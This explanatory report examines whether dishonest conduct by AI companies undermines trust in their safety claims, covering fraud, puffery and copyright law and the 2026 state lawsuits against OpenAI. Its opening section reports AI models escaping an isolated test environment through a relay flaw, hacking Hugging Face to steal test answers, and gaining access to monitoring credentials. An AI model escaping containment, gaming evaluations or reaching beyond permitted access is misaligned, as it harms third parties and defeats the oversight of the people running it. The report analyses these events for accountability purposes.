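# Whether dishonest conduct by AI companies undermines trust in their safety claims

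## Safety claims and why the public takes them on trust

AI companies make many public safety claims, which are statements about how safe their AI is, how they manage risk, or whether they keep their own safety rules. Customers, investors and governments rely on these claims but can check few of them, so whether they believe a company depends partly on its record of telling the truth. During 2026, Florida and California both sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, over its conduct on safety. OpenAI answered California that it had been open about its failures, and the courts have not yet decided either case.

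In July 2026, for example, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its tests of models' hacking ability "run in a highly isolated environment", where a model can install software packages through an internal relay but can reach nothing else on the network. The statement appeared in a post announcing that this isolation had just failed. OpenAI had weakened the models' usual refusals to hack so that it could see the most they could do. The models found an unknown flaw in the relay, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed that November, alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that such tests ran under strict control and with constant oversight. That wording is the state's paraphrase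 of OpenAI.

To check that assurance before the escape, an outsider would have needed a plan of the network, a list of the software on it, and a record of every connection the models made. To check the "constant oversight" part, they would also have needed to know who was watching, at what hours, and what happened when an alarm went off. The record would have been long. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 actions by the attacking agent, according to a letter that the Iowa Attorney General (2026) sent to OpenAI in August. It might also have been unreliable. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports, from OpenAI's later investigation, that the agents could read 956 stored secrets inside the company, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. A careful outsider would therefore want proof that no person or model had altered the tool's records.

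Even all of that might not have been enough, because OpenAI itself did not know about the flaw in the relay. The only good check would have been a serious attempt to break out. In her letter, the Iowa Attorney General accused OpenAI of failing to confirm that the environment was "in fact, secure and isolated", as quoted in Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. Whether or not the accusation is fair, only OpenAI could have confirmed this.

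### Five kinds of claim

The safety claims most people see are about products, and appear in advertising, on help pages and in advice to parents. Users, families and businesses that buy the service rely on them. In its July post, for example, OpenAI mentions that the models it sells run with "production classifiers", programs meant to stop a model from pursuing high-risk hacking. A customer can partly test a claim like this by asking for forbidden help and seeing whether the model refuses, but ten refusals are little evidence that it would still refuse someone who tried a thousand times with cleverer wording.

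Companies make a fuller version of the product claim in a system card, also called a model card, which is a report published with a new model that describes the tests the company ran and the safeguards it added. Researchers, journalists and firms that build on the model use system cards, and most other people learn of them second-hand. The cards are far more detailed than advertisements, but within legal requirements, the company decides which tests to run and how much of the results to publish, and readers cannot see the tests it left out.

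When a company says its test environment is isolated, it is making a claim about its internal practice. Companies make such claims in system cards, blog posts and testimony. Legislators at a hearing can at least ask follow-up questions, but they too must rely on the answers. Representatives of OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google struggled to give assurances about safety before the New York City Council in the autumn of 2026, according to KLVI's *AI Leaders Struggle To Address Safety Risks* (2026). The radio station labels this brief item as AI-assisted, and it deserves little weight on the details.

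AI companies make claims about their future conduct in safety frameworks, which say which dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them in a model. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its first framework in September 2023. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, 2026, provides for periodic risk reports, with rules for their external review, publication and redaction, and includes an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Regulators rely on frameworks more than the public does, because frameworks are the closest thing they have to a standard they can hold a company to.

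The public can't check a promise on the day a company makes it, and whether they can check it later depends on the promise. In July OpenAI said that it would publish a technical report on the escape within weeks, and anyone could see that it did so on August 26. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, notes that two independent research firms published reports the same day, and that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything. OpenAI had also promised to take its findings to two internal safety bodies. Outsiders can learn that such a meeting took place if the company tells them, but they are unlikely to learn whether anyone there asked a hard question.

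AI companies' claims about the size of a risk often seem to run against their own interest. A group of nonprofits asking a court to halt the work of five AI developers collected several such claims in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was about a 25% chance that the future of AI would go "really, really badly". In a paper, Google DeepMind considered harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, said in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and that there would be great companies in the meantime. The plaintiffs chose these statements because they are alarming, and some are more than ten years old.

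More sober versions appear in securities filings. In October 2026 Anthropic filed an S-1, the registration statement a company submits before first selling shares to the American public. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors there of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to the nonprofits' complaint, Anthropic amended the filing that November to add that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

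A filing is written for investors, and Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the company wrote at such length for shareholders and said little about the dangers to everybody else. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who follows the industry, goes further in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing. He thinks that Anthropic played the danger down "quite a lot" to sound like a normal company, whereas the nonprofits treat its warnings as a confession. Measurement can't settle this disagreement, because Amodei's 25% is a judgement that no test result would confirm or refute.

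The last kind is a compliance claim, in which a company says it has kept its own rules. Anthropic's Transparency Hub sets out how the company is "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments, a phrase that covers both promises it has kept and promises it has not yet kept. Compliance claims draw the most direct disputes, because each side can cite a text. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes one from February 2026. A watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments by releasing a new coding model, and had thereby violated SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect that January. OpenAI disputed this. To judge the dispute, a reader would need to know how to interpret the commitment and what OpenAI did internally before the release, and internal practice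 is hard to check.

### What outsiders cannot see

An AI company has the models, the logs and the test results, and it employs many of the people who understand them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes California's SB 53 as an attempt to work within these limits. The law relies on companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and it gives public bodies powers to verify what the companies say. The study's list of contributors illustrates how expertise is concentrated in the companies, as one contributor has since gone to work at Anthropic and another at OpenAI.

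SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The public learned of the attack because Hugging Face detected and announced it, and OpenAI came forward the following week. Axios reports that in the weeks after that, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during testing. In June, the public had almost no information from which to estimate how often such incidents happened.

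Even a simple question of fact, such as who first noticed the escape, can stay open. OpenAI wrote in its July post that its security team discovered the activity. California says in its complaint that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Both versions might be true if OpenAI's staff saw something strange but didn't understand what it was until Hugging Face called. OpenAI has time-stamped alerts and messages that would probably settle the question in an afternoon.

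A government with legal powers is better placed than a newspaper reader to check a company's safety claims, but perhaps by less than expected. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material and redacted messages. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" by publishing a technical report, commissioning an independent one and telling the organisations affected. Florida's complaint against OpenAI also shows how little a government may know first-hand. The Attorney General's office claims personal knowledge of what the company said in public, but alleges everything else "upon information and belief", meaning that it believes these things but has not seen them for itself.

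Time does not always show whether a safety claim was true, either. Hugging Face, a technology company with a security team, noticed within days that someone had broken in. Other harms are slower or harder to trace. If a chatbot worsens a user's delusions, the family may never connect the two, and the company's figures may not show it. Some safeguards exist to prevent events that are very rare anyway, such as an attack with a biological weapon, so a year without one is likely whether or not the safeguard works. Economists call something a credence good if buyers cannot judge its quality even after using it. The usual example is a car repair, where the driver never learns whether the old part needed replacing. The public likewise cannot judge much of what AI companies say about safety, even after using their products.

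A company can state in good faith that its test environment is sealed and be wrong. OpenAI, for example, did not know about the hole in its relay. People outside the company would find it hard to tell such a mistake from a lie.

### Trust, trustworthiness and credibility

Trust is the public's willingness to rely on a company, and trustworthiness is whether the company deserves it. Trustworthiness takes competence as well as honesty, since a sincere assurance is little reason to rely on people who cannot secure their own network. The credibility of a statement is how much it should raise a reasonable listener's belief, given who makes it and what they would lose by lying. An assurance that a company would give whether or not it was true has almost no credibility, even if the public likes the company.

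A company can be widely trusted without being trustworthy. Investors valued Theranos, an American blood-testing company, at about $9 billion in 2014, and the pharmacy chain Walgreens offered Theranos tests in its stores. In October 2015 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Theranos ran most of its tests on other manufacturers' machines. Federal inspectors later found failings in its California laboratory that endangered patients, and in 2022 a jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors.

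Audi, by contrast, deserved more trust than it got about the main cause of sudden acceleration in its cars. In 1986 the television programme *60 Minutes* reported that the Audi 5000 could accelerate by itself, and the company's American sales fell from about 74,000 cars in 1985 to about 12,000 in 1991. Audi maintained that drivers had pressed the wrong pedal. The US road safety regulator broadly agreed in 1989, although it thought that features of the car might have startled or confused drivers.

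Physical access resolved both cases. Inspectors entered the Theranos laboratory, and engineers could test the cars on a track. AI companies do admit some outside testers. OpenAI brought in two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how its models had behaved in the Hugging Face attack, but the company commissioned that work itself and did so after the attack.

A loss of trust does damage only where the company deserved the trust. Patients who stopped relying on Theranos were better off. Drivers who gave up a sound Audi out of fear lost a car they liked and were no safer. Whether a survey showing that people trust AI companies less than they did a year ago is good or bad news therefore depends on whether the companies deserved that trust.

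Misconduct by AI companies raises two questions that need different evidence. The first is whether it lowers trust in their safety claims, which polls and experiments can measure. The second is whether it should, which depends on what people can infer from a given piece of misconduct about a given safety claim. For instance, they would need to consider how much an exaggerated advertisement has to do with the network on which the same company tests its most dangerous models. The answers may differ, since people may be furious about a scandal that has no bearing on safety and hardly notice a false statement about a test.

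## Fraud, misleading marketing, theft and broken promises told apart

Critics accuse AI companies of fraud, false advertising, theft and betrayal, often using the terms loosely. American courts distinguish them by whether anyone made a false statement, what that person knew at the time, and who relied on the statement. For example, a company can infringe copyright without lying, or break advertising law with a claim it believes is true.

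### When a false statement is fraud

To win an ordinary fraud case, a plaintiff usually has to prove that the defendant made a false statement of fact, knew it was false or did not care, and intended the plaintiff to rely on it, and that the plaintiff reasonably relied on it and lost something as a result.

Suppose a developer's sales director tells a hospital that the company tested a diagnostic model on 10,000 patients' records, when it used only 100. If the director knew the real number, and the hospital bought the model because of the false one and later had to replace it, the hospital has a good case for fraud. If the director was repeating a colleague's typing error in good faith, there was no fraud, although the hospital might have a claim for carelessness. If the director lied but nobody at the hospital read the figure before signing, the lie did not cause the loss.

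Promises are hard to fit into this scheme because a promise about next year is neither true nor false today. But an English judge, Lord Justice Bowen, said in 1885 that the state of a man's mind is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion", and American courts take the same view. Someone who makes a promise without intending to keep it has therefore lied about their intentions, which can be fraud. If they meant it and later changed their mind, they have not lied, though they may have broken a contract. Private notes and emails matter in these cases because they are often the only evidence of what someone intended.

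Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud, forbids untrue statements of material fact in connection with the purchase or sale of securities. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that the materiality of an event that may never happen, such as a merger still under discussion, depends on both how likely it is and how much it would matter. Under that test, even a small chance that a company's AI will cause a disaster could be material, because the disaster would be so large.

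Investors who sue under the rule must show that they relied on the statement and lost money. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, does not have to show either, and for some offences, including several that apply to investment advisers, it only has to prove carelessness. Saying nothing usually carries little legal risk for a company. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2024 that silence does not violate the part of the rule on misleading statements, though a half-truth can. A developer that published nothing about its safety tests would be in a better legal position than one that announced nine good results and left out a bad one.

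Consumer protection law is easier to break. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long considered a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, on a point likely to affect what they buy. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive, so an honest error is no defence. An advertiser must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. A company that made up an accuracy figure would break that rule even if later tests confirmed it.

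None of these laws does much about puffery, which is praise too vague for anyone to prove false. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was, on its own, puffery. In 2017 another appeals court reasoned similarly about Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had broken the ethics code the company published and promoted. Shareholders argued that the code had misled them, but the court ruled that it was a set of aspirations, not a statement that everyone at the company lived up to them. Courts would probably treat "Safety is our highest priority" the same way. A statement that a test network has no route to the internet is either true or false, so a company that wants to sound safe at little legal risk has a reason to make vaguer claims instead.

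### AI that was not there

Most of the AI fraud cases regulators have brought concern AI washing, meaning false or exaggerated claims about a company's use of AI or what its AI can do. *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, April 2025) describes the case against Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate. Users could tap "buy" on a pair of sneakers on any retailer's site, and the app was supposed to choose the size, fill in the address and pay. Saniger, who raised more than $40 million, told investors that AI did this without human help, except in unusual cases. Prosecutors allege that the true rate of automation was effectively zero, and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call center typed in the orders by hand.

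To convict Saniger, prosecutors must show that he knew his claims were false. They allege that he restricted access to an internal dashboard showing the automation rate, told employees to keep the rate secret, and justified this by calling it a trade secret. *The First Real Test* (2026), a client alert from Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that defends companies in such cases, adds that, according to the charges, Saniger had staff process investors' orders first so that the app would look seamless to them, and claimed a success rate of 93% to 97%. An executive who believed in the technology would have had little reason to do any of this.

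Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025), and the court released him on a $250,000 bond that lets him live in Spain. When Quinn Emanuel wrote in June 2026, pretrial motions were due in September and the next conference was set for November 5. The SEC's parallel civil suit was further behind because the agency had to serve him with papers in Spain. The firm describes the prosecution as the first case about AI disclosures to head toward trial instead of a settlement.

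Human checking is an ordinary way to run and improve an AI product, so it is not by itself evidence of fraud. Whether it is deceptive depends on what the company told its customers and investors about it. *Criminally Overhyped* (Hodge, 2026), an overview of AI washing for risk managers, describes criticism of Amazon in 2024 over its "Just Walk Out" shops, where cameras and sensors work out what each customer takes. Reports alleged that about 1,000 workers in India had been checking almost three-quarters of the transactions. Amazon called the reports erroneous and said the staff were reviewing the system.

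The SEC's first two AI-washing cases, in March 2024, were much smaller. Delphia, an investment adviser, said it used machine learning to "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big", and Global Predictions called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". The SEC found both statements false or misleading. Delphia paid a penalty of $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000. Both firms settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court has tested them.

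A guilty plea is stronger evidence. The SEC alleged that Paul Roberts, who ran the advertising company Kubient, fabricated results for software meant to detect fake ad views with AI. Kubient told investors that the software had processed hundreds of millions of rows of data, but the SEC said it had analysed no actual data. Federal prosecutors separately charged Roberts over what they called an accounting fraud scheme. He pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison.

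Quinn Emanuel sees nothing new in these cases and compares them with Theranos and the truck maker Nikola. In each case, the firm says, a company claimed its technology could do something that it either could not do or did by hidden means. The SEC alleged, for example, that a promotional video made Nikola's prototype appear to be driving when it was rolling down a slope.

Investors also sue. Cornerstone Research, a consulting firm that tracks securities class actions with Stanford Law School, counted seven related to AI in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 12 in the first half of 2025. According to Skadden (2026), another law firm, plaintiffs typically allege that a company overstated the savings from AI, relabelled old technology as AI, hid problems with licensing or performance, or exaggerated how quickly it could put AI to use. Cornerstone's figures are counts of complaints, and courts dismiss many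 securities suits before trial.

Almost all of these companies are accused of overstating what their AI could do. A frontier developer accused of a false safety claim is usually accused of understating how dangerous its AI is. Nate's app put its customers in no danger, even if, as alleged, a person in the Philippines placed their orders instead of AI.

### Accuracy claims and the Texas hospitals

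Exaggeration becomes a safety issue when someone relies on the product for protection or care. In September 2024 the FTC announced Operation AI Comply, a group of cases against deceptive AI claims. Several later cases concerned accuracy.

The case with the least bearing on safety involved Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado advertised 98% accuracy, but the FTC alleged in 2025 that independent tests had put it at 53% on general writing, barely better than chance. IntelliVision sold facial recognition software that it described as free of racial and gender bias. The FTC alleged that it lacked adequate evidence for this and had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people, not the millions it had claimed. Biased facial recognition can lock people out of a building or lead to a false accusation, so a buyer could reasonably treat IntelliVision's claim about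 bias as a claim about harm.

Evolv sold AI weapon scanners to schools. The FTC alleged in November 2024 that Evolv had exaggerated how well the scanners could tell weapons from harmless belongings, and pointed to a school where a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing. Evolv agreed to stop making unsupported claims and to let some schools cancel their contracts. It said the inquiry was about past marketing language, not whether the system was useful. All three companies settled, so no court ruled on the allegations.

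The closest precedent for a dispute over an AI safety claim is the Texas attorney general's settlement with Pieces Technologies. The Dallas company sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records for doctors and nurses. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, at least four major Texas hospitals used the product, and the company had recently announced that it had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. AI systems sometimes present false statements as true, which are called hallucinations. Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, which is the same rate.

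If the rate meant fewer than one severe hallucination per 100,000 summaries, then 5.4 million summaries would contain fewer than 54. If it meant fewer than one per 100,000 statements, and each summary had 20 statements, they would contain fewer than 1,080. A hospital would also need to know which mistakes counted as severe. A wrong dose presumably would, but a wrong admission date might not.

Collecting evidence for such a low rate takes a lot of work. Suppose doctors check *n* randomly chosen summaries and find no severe errors. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 1 in 100,000, *n* has to be about 300,000 for that chance to fall to 5%. At one minute per summary, that would take 5,000 hours, and if the doctors found even one severe error, they would need a larger sample.

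Texas investigated Pieces under its consumer protection law, which allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024). They settled in September 2024 through an "assurance of voluntary compliance", a formal promise about future conduct, and Pieces paid no fine. The state worded its allegations cautiously, calling the metrics "likely inaccurate" and alleging that the claims "may have violated" the law, as quoted in *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, a commentary by the law firm Kelley Drye. Pieces denied any violation and said it had reported its hallucination rate accurately.

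Under the settlement, if Pieces advertises such a metric, it must explain clearly what the metric means or have an independent auditor substantiate it. The company also agreed to make sure that hospital staff understand how far they should rely on the software, according to Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement*. These terms would help a hospital more than a fine would, because a hospital that knows how the metric is defined can check a sample of summaries itself.

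The two sides then disagreed about whether the case concerned safety. Attorney General Ken Paxton presented it as a case about accuracy and safety, and said that companies selling AI for high-risk settings must be open about its risks, because "anything short of that" endangered Texans. Pieces accused Paxton of misrepresenting the agreement. In a statement that Alder reports in *The HIPAA Journal*, the company said that the agreement "makes no mention of the safety of Pieces products" and dealt only with how the company reported hallucinations, and that nobody had evidence of a risk to the public. Pieces added that the industry had no common way of classifying such errors.

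Pieces has a point about the document, and the state never showed that a patient had been harmed, but the company's main argument is weak. Doctors use these summaries to decide on treatment, so the rate of severe errors in them is a measure of safety even if nobody calls it one. The company itself graded hallucinations by severity, which suggests it knew they could have consequences. The lack of a common standard, which Pieces pointed out, also helps explain why the advertisement was risky. Without an outside definition to consult, readers would naturally have taken "less than 0.001%" to mean that they could stop worrying.

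### Pirated books and copied secrets

When people accuse AI companies of theft, they mostly mean copying. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a group of authors sued Anthropic for using their books without permission. The company had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries. Later it bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that Anthropic's training of a model on books was fair use, as was its scanning of printed books it had bought. Fair use is an exception that allows some copying without the copyright owner's consent, and he found the training "exceedingly transformative". He ruled that downloading pirated copies to keep in a permanent company library was not fair use, and ordered a trial over those copies. He wrote that buying a copy of the same book later would not cancel the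 liability, although it might reduce the damages.

Anthropic settled that September without admitting liability. It agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 482,000 works, and to destroy the pirated files. The authors gave up only claims about past conduct. They did not license future training or give up claims over what Anthropic's models might write. The ruling that training was fair use stood, though it does not bind other judges.

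The size of the payment isn't an admission of guilt either. Copyright law allows up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement, or about $72 billion for 482,000 works, and a company that thought it had a good defence might still have paid $1.5 billion to avoid that risk. Judge Alsup's ruling is firmer evidence against Anthropic, because it rested on the company's own records of where the books came from. Alsup quoted Amodei, the chief executive, as wanting to avoid the "legal/practice/business slog" of getting books lawfully.

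None of this required a false statement. Infringement is copying without permission, and a company that openly announced its piracy would be just as liable. The Supreme Court distinguished infringement from ordinary theft in 1985 because the owner still has the work, although Alsup wrote of books that Anthropic "stole". The case is good evidence that Anthropic was willing to break a rule when following it was slow and costly, but much weaker evidence that the company misleads people.

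Trade-secret cases come closer to deception, because an employee who takes confidential files usually breaks a promise to the employer. In September 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had hired away xAI's staff to obtain source code and other secrets. OpenAI called the suit part of Musk's "ongoing harassment" and said it had no interest in other laboratories' secrets. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed the complaint because it described what departing employees had done but gave too little reason to think that OpenAI itself had done anything wrong. The judge allowed xAI to revise the complaint.

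### OpenAI's founding promise

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. Musk was one of its founders and gave it about $38 million. He left the board in 2018, and OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary the next year. In 2024 Musk, who by then owned a competitor, sued. He alleged that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had taken his money on the promise of a charity and then enriched themselves. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), OpenAI replied that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever and that Musk was suing because he had failed to get control of the company.

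Whether this could be fraud depended on what the founders intended in 2017. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) describes the evidence that persuaded Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to let the fraud claims go to trial. In September 2017 a board member, Shivon Zilis, told Musk that Brockman wanted to continue with the nonprofit. Two months later Brockman wrote in a private note that he did not want to say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". A b-corp is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

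Brockman may have known that the assurance to Musk was hollow, or he may have been trying, as an honest person would, to avoid making a promise he might not keep. The judge decided only that a jury should hear the evidence, and OpenAI called the whole suit baseless.

No jury decided whether the note was evidence of fraud. Mekelburg and Burnson (2026) report in *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial* that Gonzalez Rogers let Musk drop his fraud claims on April 24, 2026, three days before jury selection, which left two of the 26 claims in his complaint. Musk said he wanted to streamline the case. *Elon Musk drops fraud claims v. Sam Altman, OpenAI* (2026), a post on the law blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, explains that he gave up little by dropping them, because he had stopped asking for compensation for himself and the judge had already ruled that he could not win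 punitive damages without it.

That left unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust, which is the misuse of money given for a particular charitable purpose. On May 18, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. The jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about the deadline, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026).

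The jury found that Musk had known, or should have known, about the conduct he complained of more than three years before he sued. It did not decide whether that conduct broke a promise, but each side has claimed more than the jury found. OpenAI's lead trial lawyer said that the finding confirmed the suit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", as Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports. Musk wrote that Altman and Brockman had without question stolen a charity and that the only question was when, and he announced an appeal. An appeal may not settle whether a promise was broken either. Gonzalez Rogers said that substantial evidence supported the finding on timing, and Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, notes that this was a question of fact, which is hard to overturn.

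### Altman's candour

The trial did produce sworn testimony about whether Altman tells the truth. OpenAI's board had dismissed him in November 2023 and reinstated him within days. Helen Toner, a director at the time, testified that no single event had caused the dismissal, and described a "pattern of behavior" concerning his honesty and resistance to the board's oversight. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the former chief scientist, confirmed that he wrote the board a memo in 2023 accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had undermined her and had not always told the truth.

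Altman rejected all of this. When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked whether he was completely trustworthy, Altman paused and said, "I think so." He later called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), he would not accept that the board had fired him for lying, and he blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. KEYT quotes him as saying, "I was not trying to deceive the board."

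Molo also raised a possible half-truth. Altman told a Senate committee in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, but did not mention that he held an indirect interest through another company he had invested in. Whether the omission misled anyone depends on how large the interest was and what the senators wanted to know. If they were asking whether he stood to gain from OpenAI's success, a full answer would have mentioned it. Altman testified that he had fully disclosed the conflicts arising from his other business ties and had stepped back from decisions where appropriate.

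The witnesses had reasons to resent Altman. Toner and another critical director, Tasha McCauley, lost their seats when he returned. Sutskever changed sides within days, signed a letter calling for Altman's return, and later said he regretted his part in the affair. He testified that he had been trying to save the company from destruction. That explains why he wanted Altman back, but it isn't a retraction of his memo. Four people who had worked closely with Altman gave sworn testimony criticising his honesty, which is serious evidence about his dealings with colleagues, even though the jury did not have to decide whether they were right.

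Evidence that any of it concerned safety is thinner and conflicting. Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), reports that he told the board that a joint safety panel with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, and that Toner found it had approved only one. If so, he made a false safety claim to the people overseeing him, though he may have been mistaken. However, OpenAI said in March 2024 that an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale had found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety, or about what the company told investors and customers. OpenAI commissioned that investigation and published only a summary of it.

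The table below lists the kinds of misconduct this section covers. If a case is undecided or was settled, its entry describes what the accusers allege.

| Kind of conduct | Example | Does it involve deceiving anyone? | Does it touch safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud on investors | Nate (founder pleaded not guilty); Kubient (chief executive pleaded guilty) | Yes, knowingly | Not in these cases |
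| Misleading investment marketing | Delphia and Global Predictions (settled) | Yes, clients and investors | No |
| Misleading accuracy claims | Workado, IntelliVision, Evolv and Pieces (all settled) | Yes, buyers, though perhaps not on purpose | Directly for Evolv and Pieces, less for IntelliVision, hardly for Workado |
| Puffery | Hewlett-Packard's ethics code | Not in the eyes of the law | Only if the vague praise is about safety |
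| Copyright infringement | *Bartz v. Anthropic* (settled after a partial ruling) | Not necessarily | No |
| Taking trade secrets | xAI's suit against OpenAI (complaint dismissed, with leave to revise) | Often, because an employee breaks a confidence | Not directly |
| Broken founding promise | *Musk v. OpenAI* (dismissed as too late) | Only if the founders never meant to keep it | Indirectly, through who controls the company |
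| Lack of candour toward directors | Testimony about Altman (he denies it) | Yes, the people overseeing him | Disputed |

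## Lawsuits that call the safety claims themselves false

In an AI-washing case, the public learns that a company lied about what its AI could do, but has to guess whether it would also lie about danger. The states suing OpenAI allege that its safety claims themselves are false. Florida and eight other states dispute that ChatGPT is safe for its users, especially teenagers. California disputes that OpenAI tested its dangerous models in sealed environments and monitored them.

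### Florida and the promise to parents

Florida sued first, on June 1, 2026, in a state court in Highlands County. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) begins with a screenshot of OpenAI's page about parental controls, as a law scholar notes in the University of Auckland's *Is OpenAI putting profit over public safety?* (2026). The first numbered paragraph, which follows the screenshot, reads in full, "Not so."

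The suit has ten counts. Four rest on Florida's consumer protection law, two on negligence and two on product liability. The other two allege fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Altman is personally a defendant in every count except fraud, which names only OpenAI's companies. Florida alleges he chose which features went into ChatGPT and overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

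Florida objects to a LinkedIn post in which OpenAI wrote that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", and to a web page that calls safety "core to our mission". It also objects to Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". Florida argues that people who believe this apparently ordinary boast may trust a chatbot with their health. It cites a study in which AI misdiagnosed people as often as they misdiagnosed themselves.

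Florida challenges the LinkedIn post mainly by pointing to how ChatGPT accounts work. It alleges that anyone can use the free version without an age check, and that the paid version asks for an age but cannot verify it. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, but they work only if a family chooses to link the child's account to a parent's. Even then, Florida says, ChatGPT alerts the parent only in "limited situations", and parents cannot ask to see what their child has told it.

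Florida also cites tests in which researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as teenagers. In a typical conversation, ChatGPT gave them a brief warning and then detailed advice on drug use, extreme diets or self-injury. The state also links ChatGPT to deaths, violence or delusions involving more than a dozen named people. One is Adam Raine, who was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. In that case, OpenAI denied causing his death and said ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

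Little of this evidence comes from inside OpenAI. Florida took most of it from newspapers, published studies and other people's lawsuits, and its account of Altman's character relies heavily on one *New Yorker* article from April 2026. Some of the studies cover several chatbots, so a court would need to know how ChatGPT performed on its own. If the case goes ahead, Florida's lawyers can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, which should produce better evidence.

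Florida wants the court to order OpenAI to stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks, and to stop collecting data from children under 13 without telling their parents and getting their consent. It also wants damages, and penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. The total penalty would depend on how the court counted violations. Florida says tens of thousands of ChatGPT users are under 13. If there were 20,000, and each counted as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $200 million. If the court instead counted each misleading advertisement once, the maximum might be less than $1 million.

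OpenAI did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked about the suit, according to Fortune (2026). It responded in October, when more states made similar accusations.

### Eight more states, and a chatbot that seems to care

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14 under consumer protection law. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) reports that they accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The harms they allege resemble those in Florida's complaint. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) lists dangerous medical advice, encouragement of paranoia, and coaching people to kill themselves or hurt others.

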